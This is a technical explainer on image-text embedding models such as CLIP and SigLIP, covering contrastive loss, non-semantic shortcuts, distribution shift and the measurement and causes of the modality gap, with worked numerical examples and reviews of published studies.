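# Non-semantic shortcuts in image-text embeddings and how to detect them under distribution shift

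## What image-text embeddings, shortcuts and distribution shift are

A contrastive image-text model has two neural networks, called encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, called an embedding. Both encoders produce vectors of the same length, so simple arithmetic can compare a picture with a sentence. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known example, and SigLIP, from Google DeepMind, is another. Engineers use these embeddings to build image search, image classifiers and parts of image generators, and they usually treat closeness between two vectors as closeness in meaning.

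Besides the meaning of its input, an embedding can carry information about whether the input was an image or a text, which dataset it came from, which camera took the picture and how the file was compressed. This information doesn't always affect the model's answers, but when it does, they can go wrong on data from a new source.

### Training on matched pairs

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs they collected from the web. They trained its two encoders together to match the images in a batch with their captions. A linear projection maps each encoder's output into a shared space, and the model then divides the resulting vector by its length, so every embedding has length 1. The dot product $x\cdot y$ of two embeddings $x$ and $y$ is therefore their cosine similarity, the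 cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

CLIP's training batches held 32,768 pairs, but three are enough to show the computation. The similarities below are invented.

| | "a dog on a sofa" | "waves on a beach" | "a dog beside a bicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo 1 (sofa) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
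| photo 2 (beach) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| photo 3 (bicycle) | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

The true pairs lie on the diagonal. For $N$ pairs, with image embeddings $x_i$ and text embeddings $y_i$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

where $t$ is a scale factor, the inverse of what the literature calls the temperature. Set $t = 10$ and take photo 3. The numerator of the first fraction is $e^{2.2} = 9.03$. The denominator adds the two wrong captions, $e^{2.0} = 7.39$ for the sofa and $e^{0.6} = 1.82$ for the beach, which makes 18.24. So the model gives the right caption a probability of 0.49, and the term contributes $-\log 0.49 = 0.70$ to the loss. The second fraction fixes the bicycle caption and runs down its column over the photos: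 9.03 out of 15.73, or 0.57, for a contribution of 0.56. All six terms together average 0.42. A model with no idea which caption went where would score $\log 3 = 1.10$. Training lowers the figure by raising the diagonal and pushing down everything else, and the near miss at 0.20 feels most of the push.

CLIP's temperature began at 0.07, a scale of about 14, and training could raise the scale to at most 100. At 100, the same row for photo 3 gives the right caption a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.49. A difference of 0.02 in cosine similarity is then nearly decisive, so a component of the vector too small to see in a plot can still change an answer.

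This loss is a form of InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) named in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. They interpret it as the ordinary cross-entropy of a classifier that must pick the one true partner from a set of candidates. They also showed that the best possible score measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a similar interpretation for very many wrong candidates, where the loss compares the process that samples matching pairs with the model's own distribution. Neither account contains a term for meaning, so if one web shop compresses all its photographs in the same way and writes all its captions in the same house style, that regularity helps to match pairs just as a dog in both picture and text does.

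Adding 0.1 to all nine similarities doesn't change the loss, because the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator of each fraction and cancels. The formula also counts every other caption in the batch as wrong, so if two photos each show a dog on a sofa, each photo's caption counts as wrong for the other. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) calls this assumption noisy and imperfect. Its model, SigLIP, treats each cell of the table as a separate yes-or-no question and adds a learned bias to the scaled similarity, so the absolute level of the similarities does affect training. But *BiCLIP* (2026) points out that people typically classify images with SigLIP by applying a softmax over the candidate classes, and then adding a constant to every similarity again has no effect.

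### From vectors to answers

A readout is the operation that turns embeddings into an answer, and the same embeddings can be used with several readouts. To classify a photograph, one puts each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", embeds the resulting texts and applies the softmax to their similarities with the image. Radford and colleagues describe this as a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. Their best model used this method to reach 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, without training on any of its 1.28 million labelled examples.

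Retrieval ranks a collection of images by their similarity to a given text, or a collection of texts by their similarity to a given image. Nearest-neighbour search can also stay within one modality (one kind of input), for example to find the stored photographs most like a given photograph. For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity and straight-line distance give the same ranking, since $\|x-y\|^2 = 2 - 2\,x\cdot y$. A mixed index holds both images and texts, and a query may return either.

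### Shortcuts, visible and invisible

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear top right or bottom left, and the moons top left or bottom right. The network scores well on new pictures with the same arrangement but falls to chance when the positions change, because it learned position and ignored shape. Both features separated the training classes, so the training data did not determine which one the network should use. A more serious example is a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on but did much worse on scans from others. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a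 metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differ between hospitals.

We also use "shortcut" for the cue as well as the rule. In this sense, a shortcut is a cue that the model relies on and that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Grass behind cows could become a shortcut in any dataset of farm photographs, but it is one only when a model's answer depends on the grass.

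For a model to learn a shortcut through contrastive training, the cue must also help match images to captions. Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*. They gave every image in two caption datasets its own meaningless number, pasted the digits onto the image and appended them to its captions. CLIP, fine-tuned on these data, and a smaller model trained from scratch both retrieved perfectly when the test data also carried numbers. Without the numbers, the smaller model's retrieval score fell to zero, and CLIP did worse than before fine-tuning. When the digits appeared only on the images or only in the captions during training, they did almost no harm. A statistical association between a type of caption and a type of image is enough to create a shortcut, even if the caption doesn't name the cue.

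Grass, textures and watermarks are cues a person can see, and grass at least is part of what the picture shows. A non-semantic signal is information in the embedding about something other than what the image or text depicts or says, such as its modality, dataset of origin, camera or compression. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes in much the same way between visible biases and pixel-level traces of camera and file processing, which people mostly can't see. Looking at a model's mistakes can reveal a background cue but not a compression setting.

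Words printed in an image can be semantic or non-semantic, depending on the task rather than on any property of the pixels. CLIP learned to read some text during training, and *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) concerns captions that repeat words visible in the picture. The title on a film poster is content that a search engine should be able to read, but a seller's name across the corner of a photograph of a chair is noise. Printed words are semantic if changing them should change the answer. Otherwise, a model that responds to them is using a shortcut.

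### In-distribution and out-of-distribution data

Data are in-distribution for a model when they come from the same source as its training data and were generated and sampled in the same way. Otherwise they are out-of-distribution. A common special case is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, a model trained on photographs might be tested on drawings, where the correct label for a cow is still "cow".

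Distribution shift is a relation between two datasets, so whether a test set is shifted depends on what the model was trained on. ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's classes, is a common test of robustness because ImageNet contains mostly photographs. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) compared it with LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web that others have used to train open versions of CLIP. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches in LAION-400M, against 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. For ImageNet's validation photographs, the figures were 0.14% in LAION-400M and 2.67% in ImageNet. A model trained on LAION-400M has therefore seen near-duplicates of a larger share of the sketches than of the photographs. CLIP correctly classified up to 69%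 of the duplicated sketches, against 35% of those without close counterparts in the training data. But similarity doesn't fully explain its accuracy. When the researchers removed the highly similar images from LAION and retrained the model, accuracy on the corresponding tests fell only a little.

Corruptions have the same problem. ImageNet-C adds blur, noise and compression artefacts to clean photographs, and Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found pictures with similar flaws in LAION. They built replacement corruptions odd enough to be rare on the web, such as photographs reassembled from tiles of other photographs. To check that the new images were further from the training data, they compared image-feature statistics and got a distance from LAION of about 70, against about 40 for ImageNet-C. They took the features from a CLIP encoder, which is a reasonable choice, but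 it means the distance depends on the same kind of embedding whose distortions one may want to measure.

Confirming that a dataset is out-of-distribution requires access to the model's training data. OpenAI published CLIP's weights but not the 400 million image-text pairs it was trained on, and the WebLI data used to train SigLIP are also private. For these models, calling a dataset out-of-distribution is a guess, though some guesses are better supported than others. LAION-2B is not an independent substitute for CLIP's training data, because OpenAI's CLIP was used to filter its two billion pairs. Geirhos and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell two datasets apart. This can show that the datasets differ, but not which one is closer to the private training data. When the training data are private, it is safer to name the two datasets and describe how they differ than to call either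 one out-of-distribution.

### Encoded, dominant, used

Someone who reports a non-semantic signal in an embedding may be making any of three claims, and people regularly treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

A signal is *encoded* if one can read it from the embedding. The usual test is a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder's embeddings to predict a label, such as which camera took the image. Its accuracy on held-out examples is then compared with chance. High accuracy shows that the information is present and easy to extract. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that a linear classifier can't read. When van den Oord and colleagues probed speech embeddings for the sounds being spoken, a linear classifier reached 64.6% accuracy, and adding one hidden layer raised this to 72.5%.

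Suppose a newspaper archive holds photographs from two cameras, and a probe predicts the camera from a photograph's embedding with 95% accuracy. The embeddings encode the camera, but it isn't the dominant source of variation. The difference between the cameras accounts for 0.2% of the variation among the embeddings, and most of the rest comes from the subjects of the photographs.

A signal is *dominant* if it accounts for much of the variation in the embeddings. Principal components are the standard way to find such signals. The first component is the direction along which the embeddings vary most after their mean is subtracted. The second is the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and so on. The calculation uses no labels, so someone still has to work out what each component represents. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug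 or a Feature?*, plotted CLIP's embeddings of photographs and their captions on the first three components. The images and texts formed two clearly separate clouds, and this separation is called the modality gap.

In a hypothetical museum's collection, photographs and captions separate in this way, with the first component carrying 40% of the variation. A visitor types a phrase and the system ranks the photographs. Shifting every photograph's vector by the same amount towards the captions, without rescaling, changes every score by the same constant, so the ranking stays the same. This search therefore does not use modality, even though modality is dominant in the embeddings. If the museum then adds its captions to the same index, the readout changes but the original embeddings do not. The phrase may now lie closer to nearly all the captions than to any photograph, which would fill the first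 page of results with text.

A signal is *used* if changing it while holding the content fixed changes the model's output. Whether a signal is used therefore depends on the readout applied to the embedding and on which property of the output is measured. Chowers and colleagues report that moving one modality towards the mean of the other left the accuracy of many real models intact but made their answers less likely to change under small perturbations. Measuring accuracy alone would have suggested that these models did not use the gap between modalities.

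The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier is one suitable readout for such tests. It stores labelled embeddings, finds the $k$ most similar to a new one and takes a vote among their labels. It has no trained weights that could discount a nuisance signal, so anything that changes the neighbours can change the answer. Stojnić and colleagues use a linear probe to test what the embedding encodes and a k-NN classifier to measure how far that information interferes with recognising the object.

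A signal can change a model's answer even if it accounts for little of the variation among embeddings. Suppose a wildlife survey uses a model that, on content alone, scores a photograph of a husky at 0.252 for "husky" and 0.249 for "wolf". The model's training photographs of wolves came mostly from trail cameras with one compression setting, and that setting adds 0.005 to the score for "wolf". If a trail camera with that setting took the husky photograph, the model labels it a wolf. If the file is then re-saved with another program, the model labels it a husky again. Compression might explain only a thousandth of the variation among all the embeddings, and a plot of the leading components would not show it, but it changed the label because the two content scores were only 0.003 apart. The embedding must encode the compression signal in some form, since the readout uses only the embedding,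 but a linear probe could still miss it.

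## Finding the strongest signal in an embedding space

Finding a small signal, such as the compression setting that caused a husky to be classified as a wolf, requires knowing in advance what to look for. A dominant signal is easier to find because principal component analysis reveals it without labels. In a pool of CLIP or SigLIP image and text embeddings, the dominant signal is usually modality. The procedure below tests for this, following the main steps in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (Sharma and Saxena, 2026).

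### The procedure

1. Embed a set of images with their matching captions and scale every vector to length 1. Matching pairs keep the subject matter the same in both groups. If the images showed streets and the texts were recipes, a difference between the groups could come from topic as easily as from modality.
2. Split the pairs at random into an estimation half and an evaluation half, keeping each image together with all its captions. The split guards against accidents of the sample. In 512 dimensions, a linear classifier can divide 513 vectors into any two groups whatever, unless the vectors happen to line up in some special way.
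3. In the estimation half, average the image embeddings and the text embeddings separately. These averages are the centroids, $\mu_{\text{img}}$ and $\mu_{\text{txt}}$, and their difference $g = \mu_{\text{img}} - \mu_{\text{txt}}$ gives the modality direction.
4. Pool equal numbers of images and texts from the estimation half, subtract the overall mean and compute the first principal component, $v_1$. Then compute $g$ afresh from the evaluation half and find what share of its squared length lies along $v_1$, which is $(g\cdot v_1)^2/\|g\|^2$.
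5. Train a classifier to tell image from text. The simplest one uses only each embedding's coordinate along $v_1$. Score it on the evaluation half with the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen image has a higher coordinate than a randomly chosen text. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Below 0.5, the texts tend to have the higher coordinates, so 0 is as good a separation as 1.
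6. Repeat the comparison and the classifier with the second principal component and with random directions.

The classifier tests whether the embeddings encode modality, and the principal component tests whether modality is their strongest signal. All steps use the full vectors because UMAP and t-SNE plots distort distances.

### How much variation one axis can carry

For unit vectors with overall mean $m$, the total variance is $1-\|m\|^2$. With equal numbers of images and texts, $m$ lies halfway between the image and text centroids. If $g$ is the difference between the centroids, each is $\|g\|/2$ from $m$, so their separation contributes $\|g\|^2/4$ to the variance.

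Suppose the image and text centroids are 0.8 apart and the pooled mean has length 0.6. The separation contributes $0.4^2 = 0.16$ to the total variance of $1 - 0.36 = 0.64$, so it accounts for a quarter of the variance along a single axis. The remaining 0.48 is variance within each modality. If that were spread evenly over 512 dimensions, each axis would get about 0.0009, and the modality axis would have about 170 times the variance of any other.

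Real embeddings don't spread evenly. If the subjects of the pictures varied by more than 0.16 along some other axis, that axis could become the first component and modality the second. The procedure therefore computes $g$ and $v_1$ separately and compares them.

The share of variance explained by modality also depends on the ratio of captions to images in the pool. With five captions per image, the same two centroids would account for about 16% of the variance instead of 25%, assuming they are equally long. The share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing that ratio.

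In the same example, the average similarity between a random image and a random text, which equals the dot product of the two centroids, is 0.20, while the average between two random images is 0.52. An image is therefore 0.32 more similar on average to other images than to texts, before any match in content is considered. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, measured the same ordering in CLIP and SigLIP, where pairs from the same modality were more similar on average than pairs from different ones.

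### The measurement on CLIP and SigLIP

Sharma and Saxena tested three CLIP and two SigLIP encoders on seven datasets, in 23 combinations of encoder and dataset. The direction $v_1$, estimated on one half of the data, captured between 94.4% and 99.9% of the squared distance between the centroids in the other half. A random axis in 512 dimensions would capture 0.2% on average. The direction was also stable, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between the two halves, and it passed 62 of 63 comparisons between datasets.

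| Axis | AUC for telling image from text |
|---|---|
| first principal component | 1.0 |
| second principal component | 0.437 to 0.781 |
| 460 random axes | 0.500 on average |

The 94.4–99.9% is a share of the separation between the means, not of the variation among embeddings. In the worked example, an axis could account for 99% of that separation and only a quarter of the variance. But $v_1$ is by definition the axis with the most variance, so its close alignment with $g$ shows that modality is the largest single source of variation in these pools.

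The random-axis control is weaker than it looks because a random axis is as likely to point towards the images as towards the texts. AUCs above and below 0.5 therefore cancel, and the average is near 0.5 even if each axis separates the modalities fairly well. In the worked example, with normally distributed coordinates and evenly spread variance, a typical random axis would have an AUC of about 0.79 or 0.21. Flipping each axis so that its AUC is at least 0.5 and then reporting the range would be more informative. The comparison of squared distances doesn't have this problem, since squaring removes the sign, and its gap between 0.2% and 94.4% is very large.

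Another reservation is that 15 of the 23 combinations appear to come from classification datasets such as CIFAR-10, where the texts are prompts built from class names. These prompts are more uniform than captions, and CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so the images and texts differ in more than modality. The captioned datasets, Flickr30k and COCO, are closer to the paired design the procedure requires.

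Sharma and Saxena describe the mean separation as approximately "rank-one", meaning that a single direction accounts for nearly all of it. For one dataset this is true by construction, because any two means differ by a single vector, but they also found that this vector nearly coincides with the leading component, which is computed without labels, and that it hardly changes from one dataset to another. The term doesn't describe the spread or shape of the two groups. After they subtracted each modality's full mean, images and texts still had different distributions in 21 of the 23 combinations, and the remaining variation extended over several dimensions in all 23.

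### Why the distance between centroids is not enough

Many researchers measure the modality gap as the distance between the image and text centroids. Some square it, as *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) does, so the same embeddings can have a gap of 0.8 in one paper and 0.64 in another. Either version can be zero while the modalities stay apart. For example, if two images are at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ and two texts are at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, both centroids are at the origin, but every image-text similarity is zero. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) also makes the general point that a centroid distance of zero does not imply alignment.

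The energy distance would detect the difference in this case because it compares whole distributions. It is twice the average distance between the groups minus the average distance within each group, which for these four points is $2\times1.41 - 1 - 1 = 0.83$. *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) compares both measures across pretrained CLIP-like models and finds that neither simply follows retrieval performance. The model with the best retrieval had a large gap on both measures, while another with slightly worse retrieval had the smallest gap.

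*The Geometry of Compromise* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the gap into two quantities. The centroid gap is $\|g\|$. The distribution gap is one minus the average cosine similarity between an image and its caption, computed after subtracting each modality's centroid from its embeddings and rescaling the results to length 1. In one CLIP model, the centroid gap was 0.686 and the distribution gap was 0.685. Subtracting the means cut the centroid gap to 0.020 but left the distribution gap at 0.685.

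The distribution gap didn't change because its definition already subtracts the means. It is still large, since an image and its own caption have an average similarity of only about 0.32 even after centring. The name "distribution gap" is misleading, because shuffling the captions among the images would raise the gap to about 1 without changing either distribution. The gap measures how much images and their own captions disagree, and some of this disagreement is ordinary content, such as the colour of a sofa that the caption "a dog on a sofa" leaves out.

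Liu and colleagues also argue that the distribution gap predicts whether image embeddings can replace text embeddings better than plain image-caption similarity does. They trained a caption generator on text embeddings only, then gave it image embeddings and scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. A linear fit on the distribution gap explained 98.6% of the variation in score, compared with 69.1% for one minus the similarity. However, the models in the fit were versions of CLIP fine-tuned with their own method at different strengths, so one setting changed both the gap and the score.

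Other methods do not fall on the line. AlignCLIP, a model trained from scratch to bring the modalities together, had a distribution gap of 0.550 and a CIDEr score of 0.112. One of Liu and colleagues' own models scored 0.254 with almost the same gap (0.554), and unmodified CLIP scored 0.210 with a gap of 0.685. Liu and colleagues attribute AlignCLIP's low score to the poorer quality of its embeddings. This is plausible, but if so, the distribution gap predicts the score only among otherwise similar models.

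#### Two shells

Scaling every vector to length 1 discards some of the geometry. Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, examined CLIP's embeddings of the COCO validation set before this scaling and found that images and texts each occupy a thin shell around their own centroid. The image embeddings lay 7.59 from the image centroid on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.44, and none lay near it. Thin shells are common in high-dimensional data. Because each centroid sits in an empty region, the centroid distance is measured between two points that resemble no actual image or text.

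The image and text shells are ellipsoids rather than spheres because the embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, and they are tilted because the coordinates are correlated. Neither shell is centred on the origin. Each mean's distance from the origin was about equal to the typical spread around that mean (0.94 times the spread for images and 1.03 times for texts). Aligning the two centres doesn't make the surfaces match if their shapes and tilts differ.

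A few coordinates account for most of the offset between image and text embeddings. Levi and Gilboa scored each of the 512 coordinates by the distance between its image mean and its text mean, relative to its spread, and found nine that indicate whether an embedding came from an image or a text. A linear classifier using only two of them separated COCO's images from its captions with 100% accuracy. Overfitting is unlikely to explain this result, since the classifier had so few inputs and thousands of examples. Two coordinates were also enough in a larger CLIP model whose embeddings have 768 coordinates.

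An embedding's position within its shell is related to its content. Levi and Gilboa define an embedding's conformity as its average similarity to all the others. Conformity correlates at 0.9998 with the embedding's similarity to its modality's mean, and common scenes have higher conformity than unusual ones. An embedding's component along the mean therefore reflects how ordinary the picture or caption is, as well as its modality.

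#### Measuring neighbours instead

In *Fill the Gap*, Role, Meyer and Amblard (2025) measured the modality gap by its effect on search. They put 2,500 COCO images and their captions into one index and checked whether the top result had the same modality as the query. With CLIP, every image query returned an image first, and all but six of the 2,500 text queries returned a text first. With SigLIP, the top result always had the same modality as the query. For CLIP, the average rank of the first result from the other modality was 732 in one direction and 2,474 in the other. In the second case, nearly all the items in the query's modality ranked ahead of the first item from the other.

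The reported Fréchet distance, which compares both the means and the covariances of the two groups, was 287 for CLIP and 1.39 for SigLIP on the same pairs. Even the squared distance cannot exceed 4 for vectors of length 1, so the CLIP figure must come from embeddings that still had their original lengths. The difference between the two figures therefore reflects the scale of the vectors more than modality. The search results are easier to compare between models because they depend only on rank.

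### Concepts that appear in only one modality

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks the embeddings down further by rewriting each one as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 600,000 embeddings of COCO images and captions from each of four models, including CLIP and SigLIP. They call the directions concepts, and a concept is active for an input if the autoencoder uses it in that input's sum.

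Five dictionaries of 4,096 concepts were trained for a version of SigLIP from different random starts. Their average similarity was only 0.16, but it was 0.92 among the 512 concepts that accounted for about 99% of the total activation. Rare concepts, such as one for yaks, appeared in some runs but not others, so conclusions about individual rare concepts are unreliable.

In every model, nearly all the activation belonged to concepts that were active almost exclusively for images or almost exclusively for texts. To test whether the concepts mostly encode modality, Papadimitriou and colleagues used each concept's direction to classify embeddings as image or text. Many of the most active concepts did this very well, but a substantial number were close to chance, especially in CLIP.

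A concept can activate for only one modality even when its direction is nearly neutral between images and text, because the autoencoder keeps only the highest-scoring concepts for each input. Suppose photographs of dogs score 0.33 on a "dog" direction, captions about dogs score 0.28, and the cut-off is 0.30, so the concept activates only for images. The direction still predicts modality poorly, because both the photographs and the captions score high on it and everything else scores low. Counting single-modality concepts therefore exaggerates how much of the space encodes modality. Papadimitriou and colleagues also found that matching images and captions often activate different concepts with similar directions. For example, an image concept for surfboards is linked to a cluster of related text concepts.

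Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) dispute that last part in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*. They argue that ordinary sparse autoencoders split shared concepts into an image version and a text version, so they added a small training reward for representing an image and its caption with the same concepts. The resulting autoencoders learned many shared concepts of moderate strength and a few very strong single-modality ones, which act much like a constant added to every image or every text. In CLIP, the ratio of image-text alignment from shared concepts to alignment from single-modality concepts rose from 0.33 to 4.2. In the other five models, it rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9.

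An autoencoder rewarded for finding shared concepts will tend to find them, so Dhimoïla and colleagues tested theirs on artificial data with known concepts. The reward made no difference when the two modalities shared no identical directions. When they did share some, it raised the matching accuracy for the recovered pattern of concept use from 0.29 with the ordinary autoencoder to 0.52. This supports their criticism of the ordinary method, although 0.52 is far from full recovery. Their results also describe the autoencoders' reconstructions, which miss 12% to 26% of the variation in the real embeddings.

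Both groups find a small set of strong directions that separate images from texts, which is consistent with one dominant modality axis. They disagree about whether the rest of the alignment comes from shared concepts or from pairs of similar ones. The two kinds of dictionary reconstruct the embeddings almost equally well, so comparing reconstruction quality doesn't settle the disagreement. Dhimoïla and colleagues also conclude that the difference in means explains most of the gap but not all of the mismatch between the distributions.

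A concept that appears in only one modality can still be semantic. In *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) sort features into vision-dominant, language-dominant and cross-modal. They give visual texture and linguistic tone as examples of information that naturally belongs to one modality. Texture can be part of what a picture shows, even if few captions mention it.

### Text on its own

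If the pool contains only texts, modality can't appear among the principal components, because it doesn't vary. *LiteEmbed* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2026) computed the principal components of CLIP's text embeddings for categories such as animals, vehicles and food. The first component tracked broad meaning, and the cat breeds "Maine Coon" and "Bengal" were much closer together on it than "British Shorthair" and "SUV". On the fourth, differences between similar classes were more prominent and the broad categories were closer together.

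Agarwal and colleagues chose texts from clearly different categories, so category was unsurprisingly the largest source of variation. A pool of only cat breeds would have a different first component. In *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of the leading directions within a modality, which they attribute partly to dataset bias and artefacts of the representation. They rescaled the embeddings to give every direction the same variance before looking for clusters of meaning.

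## Why image and text embeddings separate

CLIP's training loss is lowest when every image embedding coincides with its caption's embedding and the pairs spread evenly over the sphere, so the best possible solution has no modality gap. Yet in trained models, image and text embeddings are so far apart that modality is usually the largest single source of variation. Researchers have attributed the gap to the encoders' random starting weights, the low temperature of the loss, captions that omit much of what an image shows, embeddings that occupy too few dimensions, and the contrastive loss itself.

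### A shared coordinate cancels

Suppose every image embedding has the same coordinate $a$ along some axis, and every text embedding has the same coordinate $b$ along it. Write $\tilde x_i$ and $\tilde y_j$ for the rest of each vector, so that $x_i\cdot y_j = ab + \tilde x_i\cdot\tilde y_j$. The probability that the model gives to the right caption for image $i$ is then

$$\frac{e^{t(ab+\tilde x_i\cdot\tilde y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{t(ab+\tilde x_i\cdot\tilde y_j)}}=\frac{e^{t\,\tilde x_i\cdot\tilde y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,\tilde x_i\cdot\tilde y_j}}$$

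because the factor $e^{t\,ab}$ cancels, like the 0.1 added to every similarity in the three-photograph example. The same happens when a caption has to find its image. With the rest of each vector fixed, InfoNCE therefore neither rewards nor penalises the product $ab$. The images could sit at 0.4 and the texts at −0.4, or both could sit at 0.4, and the loss would be the same.

A shared coordinate does have an indirect effect, because every embedding has length 1. A vector with 0.4 on the shared axis has a content part of length only $\sqrt{1-0.16}=0.92$. If all images have coordinate $a$ on that axis, all texts have coordinate $b$, and $u_i$ and $w_j$ are their content parts rescaled to length 1, the score is $t(ab+\rho\,u_i\cdot w_j)$ with $\rho=\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$. The loss equals that of the rescaled content parts alone at scale $t\rho$. For coordinates of 0.4 and −0.4, $\rho$ is 0.84,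 so a scale of 100 acts like a scale of 84. This raises the loss if every right caption already ranks first, but it can lower the loss if the model makes many confident mistakes. The signs of $a$ and $b$ don't affect $\rho$, so any such benefit is the same whether images and texts lie on the same side or on opposite sides.

The cancellation covers all the images moving together. For a single image it usually fails. Let $S_i$ be the total probability that the captions in a batch give to image $i$. Ignoring the rescaling to length 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to that image's coordinate on the shared axis is

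$$\frac{t\,b}{2N}\,(S_i-1)$$

At a scale of 10, the totals in the invented table of three photographs and three captions are 1.07 for the sofa photo, 1.03 for the beach and 0.90 for the bicycle. Gradient descent would move the sofa and beach photos away from the texts' side and the bicycle photo towards it. These moves add up to zero, so the average image stays put. At a scale of 100, all three totals are within 0.001 of 1 and the moves nearly vanish.

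SigLIP's sigmoid loss has no softmax to cancel a constant added to every score. It classifies each image-text pair separately as matching or not, using the score $t\,x_i\cdot y_j+\beta$, where $\beta$ is a learned bias. Increasing $ab$ raises every score, but lowering $\beta$ by the increase in $t\,ab$ offsets this exactly. The loss therefore depends on $ab$ and $\beta$ only through the sum $t\,ab+\beta$, which doesn't determine the gap. Gradient descent, however, changes both terms. In a batch of 32,768 pairs, each image has one correct caption and 32,767 wrong ones. If the scores are too high overall, training can reduce the loss by lowering the bias or by moving images and texts to opposite sides. The second change would have no effect under InfoNCE. The sigmoid loss could therefore create a gap directly, at least until the bias has adjusted. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann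 et al., 2025) reports a centroid distance on COCO of 1.05 for a SigLIP model and 0.82 for a CLIP model. The larger SigLIP distance is consistent with this explanation, but the two models also had different training data.

### Narrow cones and what training does to them

A network with random weights maps almost all its inputs to nearly the same direction. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) called this the cone effect in *Mind the Gap* and based the first explanation of the modality gap on it. In a randomly initialised ResNet, a common image network, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings was 0.99. Random noise inputs also produced a cone, so the content of the data can't be the cause. Small test networks showed little of the effect without non-linear activation functions, but two layers with a sigmoid activation reached an average cosine similarity of 0.99.

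Liang and colleagues initialised the same network 25 times, and the embeddings of the same data formed a different cone each time. CLIP's two encoders start with separate random weights, so its image and text embeddings lie in different cones before any training.

The starting position doesn't explain the whole gap, as their own experiment shows. They trained two CLIP models on COCO at a temperature of 0.01. In the ordinary model, training increased the distance between the image and text centroids from 1.19 to 1.30. In the other, they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, which cut the starting distance to 0.04, and training then raised it to 0.75. Training therefore produced a gap even when the centroids started close together, though the final gap was larger when they started far apart.

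Chowers and colleagues explain how training can preserve a gap that begins with image and text embeddings in two separate cones. They prove two theorems, both assuming that gradient descent moves the embeddings freely as points instead of updating the networks that produce them.

Their first theorem assumes two tight clusters that are much further apart than they are wide. A text slightly nearer to the images than its neighbours are is nearer to all of the images, so it gets more than its share of their probability. In the version of the loss that they use, with squared distances and temperature $\tau$, a text's total is approximately

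$$S_i \approx 1+\frac{2}{\tau}\,(\mu_{\text{img}}-\mu_{\text{txt}})\cdot(y_i-\mu_{\text{txt}})$$

Texts with a total above 1 move away from the images and texts with a total below 1 move towards them, which brings both groups closer to the text mean. Images likewise move closer to the image mean, so early training shrinks the variance of each modality along the gap. Once that variance is gone, all images share one coordinate along the gap and all texts share another, as in the cancellation argument.

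The second theorem starts from there and adds an assumption called double stochasticity. The softmax produces two tables of match probabilities, one with a row per image and a column per text, and the other with a row per text and a column per image. It makes each row sum to 1, and double stochasticity requires each column to sum to 1 as well. This holds approximately when the model confidently matches each image only to its own caption. If it holds at every later training step, each individual point's gradient along the shared axis is zero. Training then aligns the pairs only in the remaining directions, until the difference $x_i-y_i$ is the same for every pair and perpendicular to all variation in content.

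Without double stochasticity, the gap can disappear. Chowers and colleagues placed images and texts on two parallel lines, so neither group varied along the gap. Points near the middle of a line had totals above 1, and training moved them away from the other modality more than it moved the points at the ends. This bent the lines, so the points in each modality no longer shared a coordinate along the gap, and training finished with every pair aligned and no gap.

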